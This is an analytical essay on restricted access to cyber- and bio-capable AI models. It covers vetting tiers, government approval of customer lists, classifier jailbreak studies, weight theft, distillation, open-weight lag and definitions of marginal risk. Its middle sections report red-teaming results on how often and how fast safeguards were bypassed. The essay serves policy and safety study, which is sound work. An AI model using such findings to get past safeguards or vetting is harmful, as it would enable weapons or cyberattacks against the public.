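Anthropic tested its access tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations, five times each, under the safeguards for different users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt for users outside the programme. Under Defense Access, the safeguards intervened in 46 attempts, and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they never intervened, and the model completed the operation in 34 attempts.

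That last result, 68%, is almost the same as the 67.6% Anthropic published for the same model on the same benchmark without any safeguards. For this kind of work, Red Team Access therefore removed practically all the protection the filters gave. Anthropic still blocks ransomware and tests of high-risk safety systems in real time, but otherwise it relies on the vetting and on what it can detect afterwards.

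Anthropic relies on stored conversations to see how its models are used. Members of the programme must accept data retention, and by default Anthropic requires human review of what its automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption can keep it, but Anthropic then has no stored record of their exempt use to investigate later. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak does not include an exemption. OpenAI also requires customers using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval, to connect from approved internet addresses.

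Both companies try to stop approved customers from passing their access on. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access to 25, and a firm that wants to use Claude in work for clients needs further approval. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the less restricted model. OpenAI bars members from using Daybreak in services for customers and refers them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, is looser. On one of the company's smaller business plans, it applies to every user in the organisation, so approving one application can admit colleagues whom Anthropic has not individually checked.

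### A screening example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for a less restricted model and 100 of them are malicious. The developer's check rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 2% of the honest ones. It would then stop 95 malicious applicants and let in 5, but it would also turn away 19,998 of the 999,900 honest applicants.

Of the 20,093 people refused, only about one in 210 is malicious. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against anyone, and a developer that shared its list of refused applicants with other companies would be warning them almost entirely about honest people. The approved group is much safer than the applicants were. About one approved user in 196,000 is malicious, compared with one applicant in 10,000.

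Tightening the check helps less than one might hope. Suppose a stricter check catches 99% of the malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 10% of the others. One attacker gets in instead of five, but the developer turns away nearly 100,000 honest people, about 80,000 more than before.

A small programme can correct its mistakes more easily. With 200 applicants and the original rates, the developer would expect to refuse four honest ones, and its staff could phone all four. The chance of admitting a malicious applicant would be about 1 in 1,000. But members of a small programme are usually organisations. If 200 organisations each give access to 25 employees, 5,000 people can use the model. If one employee in 10,000 is malicious, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one of the 5,000 is, and checking the organisation's registration number will not identify that person.

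The example also assumes that everyone applies only once, but Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who applied weekly would have a more than 50% chance of getting access by the fourteenth attempt, after about three months. A developer can make this harder by keeping a record of the people it refuses, but that record would also flag the 19,998 honest people.

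Whether five attackers are tolerable depends on how much harm each could do. A large programme may be reasonable if each can only commit some extra fraud before the developer notices. If one person with the model could start a pandemic, five is far too many, and the developer needs a much smaller programme or strong safeguards that stay on even for approved users. The real error rates could be higher or lower than these. Neither company's account of its programme gives its error rates or the number of approved users it later removed.

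### OpenAI's case for width and Anthropic's for a head start

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group because it thought the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it did not yet have filters it trusted. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted to give the most important organisations some time to repair their software before then. Adding users does not help much if nobody can keep up with the flaws they find, and Anthropic found that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

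OpenAI argued that defence is spread over many organisations. A researcher finds a flaw, a company blocks the dangerous code before customers install it, others detect attacks in progress, and network providers hold off attackers while the repair goes out. If only the largest firms have the model, the other defenders work more slowly. OpenAI therefore recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most defensive work, and said it expected to broaden access as it got better at verifying people and monitoring misuse.

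The companies disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so it was arguing mainly about timing. OpenAI kept its most permissive model in a limited preview. Mythos Preview had also done better than GPT-5.5 on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, so OpenAI was probably widening access to a somewhat weaker tool.

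By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had partly reversed their positions on access. An independent researcher could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access and use Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for cybersecurity, with some of the blocks lifted. The same researcher, if approved for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, would still get GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard safeguards, because OpenAI reserved the version with fewer refusals for organisations in Daybreak Red. The earlier GPT-6 Astra failed nearly all of OpenAI's exploit tasks with those safeguards, so the difference is large for someone working alone. Anthropic's offer is also limited, because Defense Access often blocked the test attempts. Still, OpenAI has not applied its argument for wide access to its strongest models.

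The results so far don't settle the dispute. Glasswing's members found many flaws, which supports giving capable defenders early access. But nobody ran a comparable programme giving more people access to Mythos Preview, so it's unclear how many more flaws a larger group would have repaired, or how many attackers would have joined it. Starting with a small group at least lets a developer widen access later.

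### When the government picks the customers

In June 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the US government had approved. Glasswing had begun with more than twice as many. The smaller number limited the risk from approved users, but government approval moved part of the choice of users from the company to officials.

The following month, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House, which had issued an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, described participation as voluntary. The two sources' accounts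 are thin evidence for how much pressure the companies were under. Government involvement in some decisions is better established, because Anthropic says it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

Companies were keen to join the White House's list of "trusted partners", who can use the most advanced models before the public does. But The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that the programme confused people outside the administration. The White House had not explained the rules for membership, so a company that wanted to join could not tell whether it needed better security, a more important role in the economy or better contacts in Washington.

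There are good reasons to involve a government. It may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which a registration number will not reveal, and it doesn't make money from selling subscriptions. Voters can also remove it. But voters cannot judge a list without seeing its criteria, and a rejected company cannot show that officials misapplied an unpublished rule. Anthropic's programme is more open about this than the White House's, since an applicant can at least read which documents to supply and how long a decision should take.

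Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three options for who should set access tiers. Developers can act quickly, but nobody independent verifies their decisions. Regulators have legal authority, but their thresholds tend to be slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, with an international standards body to publish the criteria, the evidence each tier requires and the conditions of access.

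Under the proposed scheme, a model's declared purpose cannot put it in a lower tier than its abilities call for, so a developer could not escape the rules by labelling a powerful model educational. This would take the classification of models away from companies that have a commercial interest in the result. Someone would still have to check whether each tester is honest, and would make the same kinds of errors. The proposal has not been tried.

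### Does restriction concentrate power?

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricted access, but their chapter on misuse also gives the strongest reason to be wary of it. They warn that a small group could combine AI persuasion and surveillance with autonomous weapons to lock in the group's control of a society. They also worry about companies, which already lobby against rules that limit them and could use powerful AI to manipulate their customers. A programme that keeps the strongest models for approved users creates a privileged group, and whoever runs the programme chooses its members.

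Some of this happened on a small scale in 2026. Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where companies now competed on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Both developers were considering selling shares to the public, and they could present the restriction as a safety measure while charging for access. This commercial interest doesn't make the safety reasons false, but it gives outsiders cause to ask for more than a developer's word when it turns away a competitor's supplier or a critical researcher.

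Publishing a model's weights would mean that no one controls access to it. Toh and Jain oppose this for the most capable models, but they accept that open weights reduce dependence on a few providers and spread economic value beyond established firms. Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model without asking its developer.

Shevlane answers the claim that restriction must concentrate power by distinguishing wide use from shared control. When a developer publishes a model, everyone can use it, but the public gains no say over what other people do with their copies. A hosted model could serve millions of people under rules that many of them had helped to set. Developers may still choose not to share control, and someone would need to create the separate hosting body with outside advice that Shevlane suggests.

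The 2026 programmes support his distinction and give the critics grounds for concern. Use spread quickly, but control spread much less. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos in April and about 200 in June, and by October individual researchers could apply. Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and rejected applicants can reapply to the same company. The US government was the main outside party to gain influence, which matters to members in other countries. An export order suspended Mythos 5 in June, and when Anthropic restored it, a set of US organisations got it back first.

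These cases only weakly support the larger fear of permanent political control. They mostly involve defensive work, open-weight models have been following closed ones within months, and a tester whom Anthropic refuses can still apply to its rival, OpenAI. But if CNBC's sources are right that the same government must approve both companies' lists, an organisation that officials reject can't get access from either company.

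In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public institutions might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing. In October, it merged Glasswing into its own verification programme, with the US government helping to review the top tier.

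## How much protection controlled access gives

Developers restrict a dangerous model to lower the chance that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe. Hosting the model lowers that chance only if the safeguards stop most dangerous use, the weights stay secret, nobody can rebuild the model from its answers, and no equally capable model is free to download. For example, someone who can download an equally good model without safeguards has no reason to try to defeat the hosted model's safeguards. Strong safeguards therefore help most while the hosted model is much more capable than the ones anyone can download.

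### How long safeguards hold out

Anthropic has published two detailed studies of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They used a language model to turn the list into example conversations to train the classifiers, so Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining.

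To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, in this case one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none got more than six that matched the unprotected model's detail. One report looked like a complete success until the team traced it to an error in the software around the classifiers.

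Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs correct, detailed help with nearly every step of making a weapon and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Two answers out of ten may be of little use to a novice. But an expert who is missing only one step may need only one answer, and a defence that let that answer through would still pass this test.

The prototype could not be sold because it refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held back from its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. But the 95% comes from an automated test. People spent their thousands of hours of attacks on the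 prototype, so neither version had both the long human test and the low refusal rate.

A filter that stops 95% of attempts would be poor protection against someone who could keep trying, just as vetting is weaker against someone who keeps reapplying. The developer may ban the account before an attack works, but the time it takes to find a working attack is still a better measure of protection than the share of attempts blocked.

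The follow-up study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compared four versions of the system. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the testers' eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | High-risk attacks found | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
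|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production version uses little compute because it first checks the protected model's own internal activations, which takes almost no extra computation. That check sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the whole system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours.

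The cost clearly fell, but it is less certain that the protection got stronger. If the production version had been no better than the version just before it, testers would have found about 1.7 high-risk attacks on average in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and the reward scheme also changed between rounds.

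The results also depend on who does the testing. The zeros in the table cover only the testers in the reward programme, none of whom found an attack that got answers to all eight questions on the third version. Experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% in the earlier study. But their own copy of the last-generation system refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the fall came from something other than the new design. The average also doesn't show who gets refused. If one request in 200 concerned biology and all the refusals fell on those requests, the system would refuse a tenth of biologists' questions.

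Anthropic designed and paid for these tests of its own product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks the safeguards of several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers AISI obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The Anthropic studies were more reassuring on this point, because some of the attacks Cunningham and colleagues examined made the model much less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%.

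AISI also found that the effort needed for an attack can rise quickly. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one system. Finding one on another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method. AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

Seven hours is less than a working day for an expert, so a government agency or a well-funded group could repeat that effort many times. But it might deter someone with a grudge and no training. An expert's jailbreak can also spread to novices, who could then copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it. Protection therefore depends as much on how fast the developer finds and fixes a new attack as on how long the attack took to invent.

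Protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies (2025), reports that defeating biological safeguards took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Biology may be easier to defend because fewer honest users need the dangerous answers, whereas security testers ask for exploits every day. More capable models are not reliably harder to attack either. In AISI's data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness, so a company that wants strong safeguards has to work on them separately.

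### Stolen weights and copied answers

The testers in these studies all attacked the model through its interface, so they didn't test whether someone could break into the developer's servers and steal the weights. A thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards, as anyone can with published weights, but the harm would depend partly on what the thief did next. A foreign intelligence agency would probably keep the model to itself, which would give one capable group a new tool, while a thief who posted the files online would make it available to everyone.

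Restricted models may themselves make it easier to steal model weights. Both of OpenAI's Astra models solved Zero Energy, a test network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, where the goal was administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security notes that the network was entirely on the company's premises, with no cloud services, which is unusual today. The task ended when the model recovered an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. A thief would still have to find the weights and copy a very large file out of the building unnoticed. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about an AI developer's security, but it does mean that a developer's defences have to improve as models get better at intrusion, especially once attackers can run such models themselves.

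Distillation, or training a model on answers from a rival's model, is slower than stealing the model but needs no break-in. It copies behaviour that appears in those answers, so it works best on tasks the rival's model performs openly.

In July 2026, allegations of distillation arose over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in its headline that distillation may explain the shortfall. That is plausible, because the public versions of closed models refuse much of the most dangerous cyber work, which would leave a copier few examples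 to learn from. If so, safeguards protect against copying as well as direct misuse.

But the test scores show only what Kimi K3 can do, not where it learned to do it. Better evidence would be records of many linked accounts sending similar requests in bulk, and something tying those accounts to a particular company. The developer whose model was copied holds most of those records, so outsiders have to trust the developer or wait for a court or government to examine them.

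Stopping distillation completely would still leave other ways to build a dangerous model. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 to find security flaws using cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company can do this with its own computers and exercises, without querying a rival's model.

### How soon a free equivalent appears

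The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were, on average, four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best open model available and looks for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled data. This test is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the best estimate of the open model's score has to be higher than that of the closed model's.

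Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* likewise concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two, but adds that private tests may overstate the gap if they use a hosting company that runs the open model badly.

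For restricted access, how far open-weight models lag in a dangerous skill matters more than their average lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months from tests of two models on two kinds of task. On short exercises, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 may have been closer to the frontier in individual skills than in carrying out a whole attack, although AISI considers the long tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them.

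Other estimates are less favourable to open models. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI said the model was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

The measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws. It beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so on that test it showed no lag. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index and placed the same model six to seven months behind closed models. Six months is a reasonable working figure for cyber. The estimates use different tests and definitions, so they can't show whether the lag is now growing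 or shrinking.

Once an open model catches up, it may also be cheaper for attackers to use. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests of the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused some tasks, but not consistently.

A developer that restricts its model to give defenders a head start has no say in when that head start ends. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's cyber skills, and gave selected security partners controlled access in the meantime. This was a shorter version of the policy Anthropic had followed with Project Glasswing. By choosing when to publish, Z.ai also decided when the head start from other developers' restrictions would end.

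### What six months can buy

AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it cheaply. The buffer's value depends on how much defenders can fix before it ends.

Mozilla used its early access to Claude Mythos Preview to fix security bugs in its Firefox browser. It fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." However, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) partly credits the company's improved methods of directing the models and filtering their results, so another organisation with the same model might find fewer bugs.

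Suppose that a program running on a million machines has a serious flaw. Its makers get a restricted model and need two months to find the flaw, write a fix and release it. After that, half of the remaining vulnerable machines install the fix each month. Attackers get an equally good open model six months after the makers got theirs, and find the flaw immediately. By then, the fix has been out for four months and 62,500 machines are still vulnerable. If everyone had received the model on the first day, attackers could have found the flaw while all million were exposed. In this invented example, each extra month of lag after the fix is released halves the number of machines at risk, so a four-month lag would leave 250,000 vulnerable and an eight-month lag fewer than 16,000.

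The example assumes that attackers need the stronger model to find the flaw, but they can also work it out by comparing the code before and after the company fixes it. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, on its own, built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and that the company's public models could also build some when their safeguards were off.

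Open models can now also do this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 used public fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix to protect people who update late. That secrecy protects them less if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the new code.

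In the invented case, an attacker who read the fix in the second month could exploit the flaw while almost all of the million machines were still vulnerable. The six-month lead would still have helped the makers find the flaw first, but users would benefit only if they installed the update within days. If half of the vulnerable machines updated each week, only about one in sixteen would still be vulnerable after four weeks. Restricted access therefore protects a browser that updates itself much more than a hospital device that nobody has updated for years.

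Events in late 2026 support both hopeful and gloomy readings of restricted access. The developer's blog post *a year to fix security* credits Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak with many good repairs before a similar capability became freely available, but warns that almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM 5.3-flash day and night. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" and treats it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a disclosure often means that a defender found and reported the flaw, so judging whether restriction worked would require knowing how many of those flaws attackers used first.

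Defenders can repair much less when the danger is biological. No software update can make millions of people immune to a new virus, and a vaccine takes time to develop, test, produce and distribute. AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus when they used frontier models than when they used only the internet. If 10% could write one using only the internet, about 34% could with a model. The increase in actual danger is probably smaller, because someone who can write a feasible plan may not be able to carry it out in a laboratory.

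Suppose that once anyone can download a model with this kind of ability, there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses it to start a pandemic. Over ten years, the chance is about 9.6%. If developers restrict the ability for the first six months and no one misuses it during that time, the chance falls to 9.1%. The restriction removes about 5% of the risk, whereas the same six months protected 94% of the vulnerable machines in the software example.

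Even so, if the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the delay would save about 45,000 lives on average, which could easily justify some inconvenience for researchers. But most of the danger remains, and it falls much further only if people use the time well. If governments spent those six months getting every laboratory that prints DNA to screen its orders, and this halved the yearly risk, the ten-year chance would drop below 5%. Most of that improvement would come from the screening, which governments could begin before any developer had a dangerous model to restrict.

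Restricting access to each stronger cyber model gives defenders a new chance to search their code before attackers have the same tool, as long as closed models stay ahead. In biology, by contrast, the first open model that can guide a novice through the whole process would end most of the protection against that threat, and restricting later models would not restore it. AISI's cyber results cannot be used to predict how soon that might happen, because a model's lag in hacking may differ from its lag in biology.

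## What minimal risk means and who must prove it

A developer and a regulator can agree that a model must carry minimal risk and still disagree about releasing it, because "minimal" can mean at least four things. A hypothetical example shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose the yearly chance that someone uses AI to start a pandemic is 1 in 1,000 without a particular biology model, and 1.1 in 1,000 if its developer publishes the weights. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, publication adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance and causes an average of 1,000 more deaths a year.

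### Four readings

The strictest reading of "minimal risk" is near-zero absolute risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. This is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Absolute risk includes all the harm people do with the model, even harm they would otherwise have done with another tool. The invented model clearly fails this test. A search engine would probably fail it too, and this rule would keep almost every capable model private.

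A fixed threshold allows risk up to a limit chosen in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The invented model passes if the limit on added risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and fails if it is 1 in 100,000. Someone must therefore choose the number, the period and the kind of harm before a threshold can be used to judge a model.

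Another standard, from a 1974 British safety law, requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Regulators often apply this test between two fixed limits. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must show that it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

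Suppose a filter costing $1 million a year would halve the risk the hypothetical model adds. It would save an average of 500 lives a year, at $2,000 each, so the developer would have to install it. But the developer can't keep a filter on weights that other people run. Hosting the model instead of publishing its weights would therefore count as a way to reduce the risk, and a developer who wanted to publish would have to show that hosting cost grossly more than it was worth. Critics call ALARP vague, and "grossly" does leave a lot of room for argument.

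*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies the standard to complex engineering models, counts good outcomes as negative risk, so a model's benefits can offset some of its harm. Koessler and colleagues count only harm as risk and consider benefits when they set the risk limit. Their method makes the tradeoff easier to see because someone has to state how much risk the benefits justify.

The most lenient reading of "minimal risk" is small marginal risk, meaning that the model adds little risk beyond what people could already do without it. The invented model's developer might call its 10% increase in an existing danger small. The 2023 proposal includes no such comparison, so its wording better fits a limit on the model's own risk.

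### Calculating the difference a release makes

To calculate marginal risk, take the probability of each kind of harm if the developer releases the model, subtract the probability if it doesn't, and multiply by the severity. Then add up the results for all kinds of harm:

marginal risk = Σ [P(harm if released) − P(harm if not released)] × severity

A small attack and a large one count as separate kinds of harm because their severities differ. Some terms can be negative. For example, if a model helps defenders repair software more than it helps attackers break in, releasing it lowers the probability of a major cyberattack.

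The second probability is hard to estimate because, if the release goes ahead, nobody will see what would have happened without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with how often similar events happened without language models, has experts review the figures, and then estimates the same scenario with a model in it. This works less well for loss of control over an AI, because there are no past cases without AI to count. When the starting probability is zero, any added risk is an infinite percentage increase, so a rule should state marginal risk as a difference in probability. In an example limit from Koessler and colleagues, the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

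*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns the comparison into six steps for judging open-weight models and applies the steps to tools that find security flaws automatically.

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out. A lone hacker and a state agency have different resources, so the same model may help one much more than the other.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Attackers already had free tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks.
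3. List the existing defences. Companies use several layers of security and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used one to automate the search for flaws.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. In this case, defenders could run the same models on their own code.
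6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 reportedly built in 2026 have made that conclusion outdated, but the sixth step makes it easy to find what changed, which is that defenders can now count on better tools for only a few months.

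Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent. They found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences, so their method does not always favour release. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open image models made them much easier to produce for people without editing skills. Users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or phone.

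They also scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They note that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it does not show on its own that open models add risk. These six studies would therefore not stop a developer from publishing if critics had to show added risk, but the developer would have more work to do if it had to show that the added risk is small.

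Kapoor and colleagues do not offer the framework as a complete rule for releases. It does not weigh benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It may also show that developers and social media companies need to act together, but give them no reason to do so.

Whether an open-weight model counts as minimal risk can depend on what it is compared with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require the most testing for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones. A weakness is that attackers may not be able to use the closed model's full abilities. An open model that only matched the restricted Claude Mythos Preview could therefore add a great deal of risk. A fair comparison would use the abilities attackers can get from the closed model despite its safeguards and vetting.

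### Ten releases that each add 10%

If ten developers each release one model, and each release raises the current risk by 10%, the final risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. A yearly pandemic risk of 1 in 1,000 would rise to 2.6 in 1,000, causing about 16,000 more deaths a year on average. The tenth release alone would add 24% of the original risk, but its developer could truthfully report an increase of 10%.

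The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this kind of build-up to a frog in slowly heating water. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with, for example, the technology of 2023 or the most dangerous models already available. The second baseline rises with every release, and developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use.

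A stricter limit on each release would not solve this. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers can keep the same pace by making smaller releases. If the limit were 6%, for example, a developer could replace one 10% increase with two 5% increases.

The best argument for marginal risk is that the tenth developer can't undo the first nine releases. If it keeps its model private, the risk stays at 2.4 times the original, and the public loses any good the model would have done. Defences may also improve. If better screening of DNA orders cut the risk by 9% after each release, the total risk would hardly change.

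The risks from different developers can overlap too, as a commenter on the LessWrong post showed. If each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of being unsafe, the chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points because the risk from the first two is already so high.

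The best reply is that all ten developers can make the same argument. Each takes the others' releases as given, and together they create a risk that none would have been allowed to create alone. The commenter's example also supports this reply, since a rule that allows the third developer to release its model because it adds so little risk would permit an 89% chance of disaster.

Releasing a model can also add risk when an equally capable rival model is already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that the total risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. The last condition is unlikely to hold, because two models may be good at different parts of an attack. Accidents would probably increase too, since more people would be using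 risky models. Several developers nevertheless allow themselves to relax safeguards when a rival has weaker ones.

A fixed baseline or a cumulative budget would catch the build-up of risk. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) suggests both for a similar problem, in which small declines with each update eventually make a model much worse than the original. If a regulator allowed total risk to reach 1.5 times its original level, the first four releases would pass, bringing the total to 1.46, and the fifth would fail. But the fifth developer's model may be no more dangerous than the first's, so a budget favors developers who release early. It also would not stop developers in countries that ignore it.

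A rule in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. As railways get safer, for example, the standard gets stricter. Comparing an AI model with the most dangerous one available loosens the standard instead, because each dangerous release makes the next one easier to justify.

Marginal risk is useful for deciding whether withholding one model would prevent much harm. It cannot show whether total risk has grown too high, so someone other than the developers should track it against a fixed baseline.

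### The argument for putting the burden on developers

Affirmative safety means that the developer must show that the risk is acceptably low, and nobody else has to show that it is high. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators choose the kinds of risk and the limits, and that developers be required to present evidence that they stay within those limits. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of recommendations addressed to the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, contrasts this with companies' own scaling policies, under which, Miotti argues, AI counts as safe until an auditor shows that it is dangerous.

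That criticism has become less accurate. As Williams and colleagues note, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while it was still determining whether the model's abilities required them. Anthropic therefore accepted part of the burden of proof, though it still assessed the evidence itself.

The argument for affirmative safety rests on four premises. The first is that the harm may be irreversible. Miotti argues that waiting for evidence of harm makes no sense when the harm could be human extinction. This premise is strong for published weights and weaker for a hosted model, although a stolen copy or a single successful attack could still cause permanent harm.

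Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a model would help doctors save 10,000 people a year. If gathering the proof takes six months, 5,000 people die whom the model would have helped save. If the model also has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people, the expected number of deaths from that risk is 500. The model would fail a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of such a disaster, even though releasing it immediately would save more lives on average.

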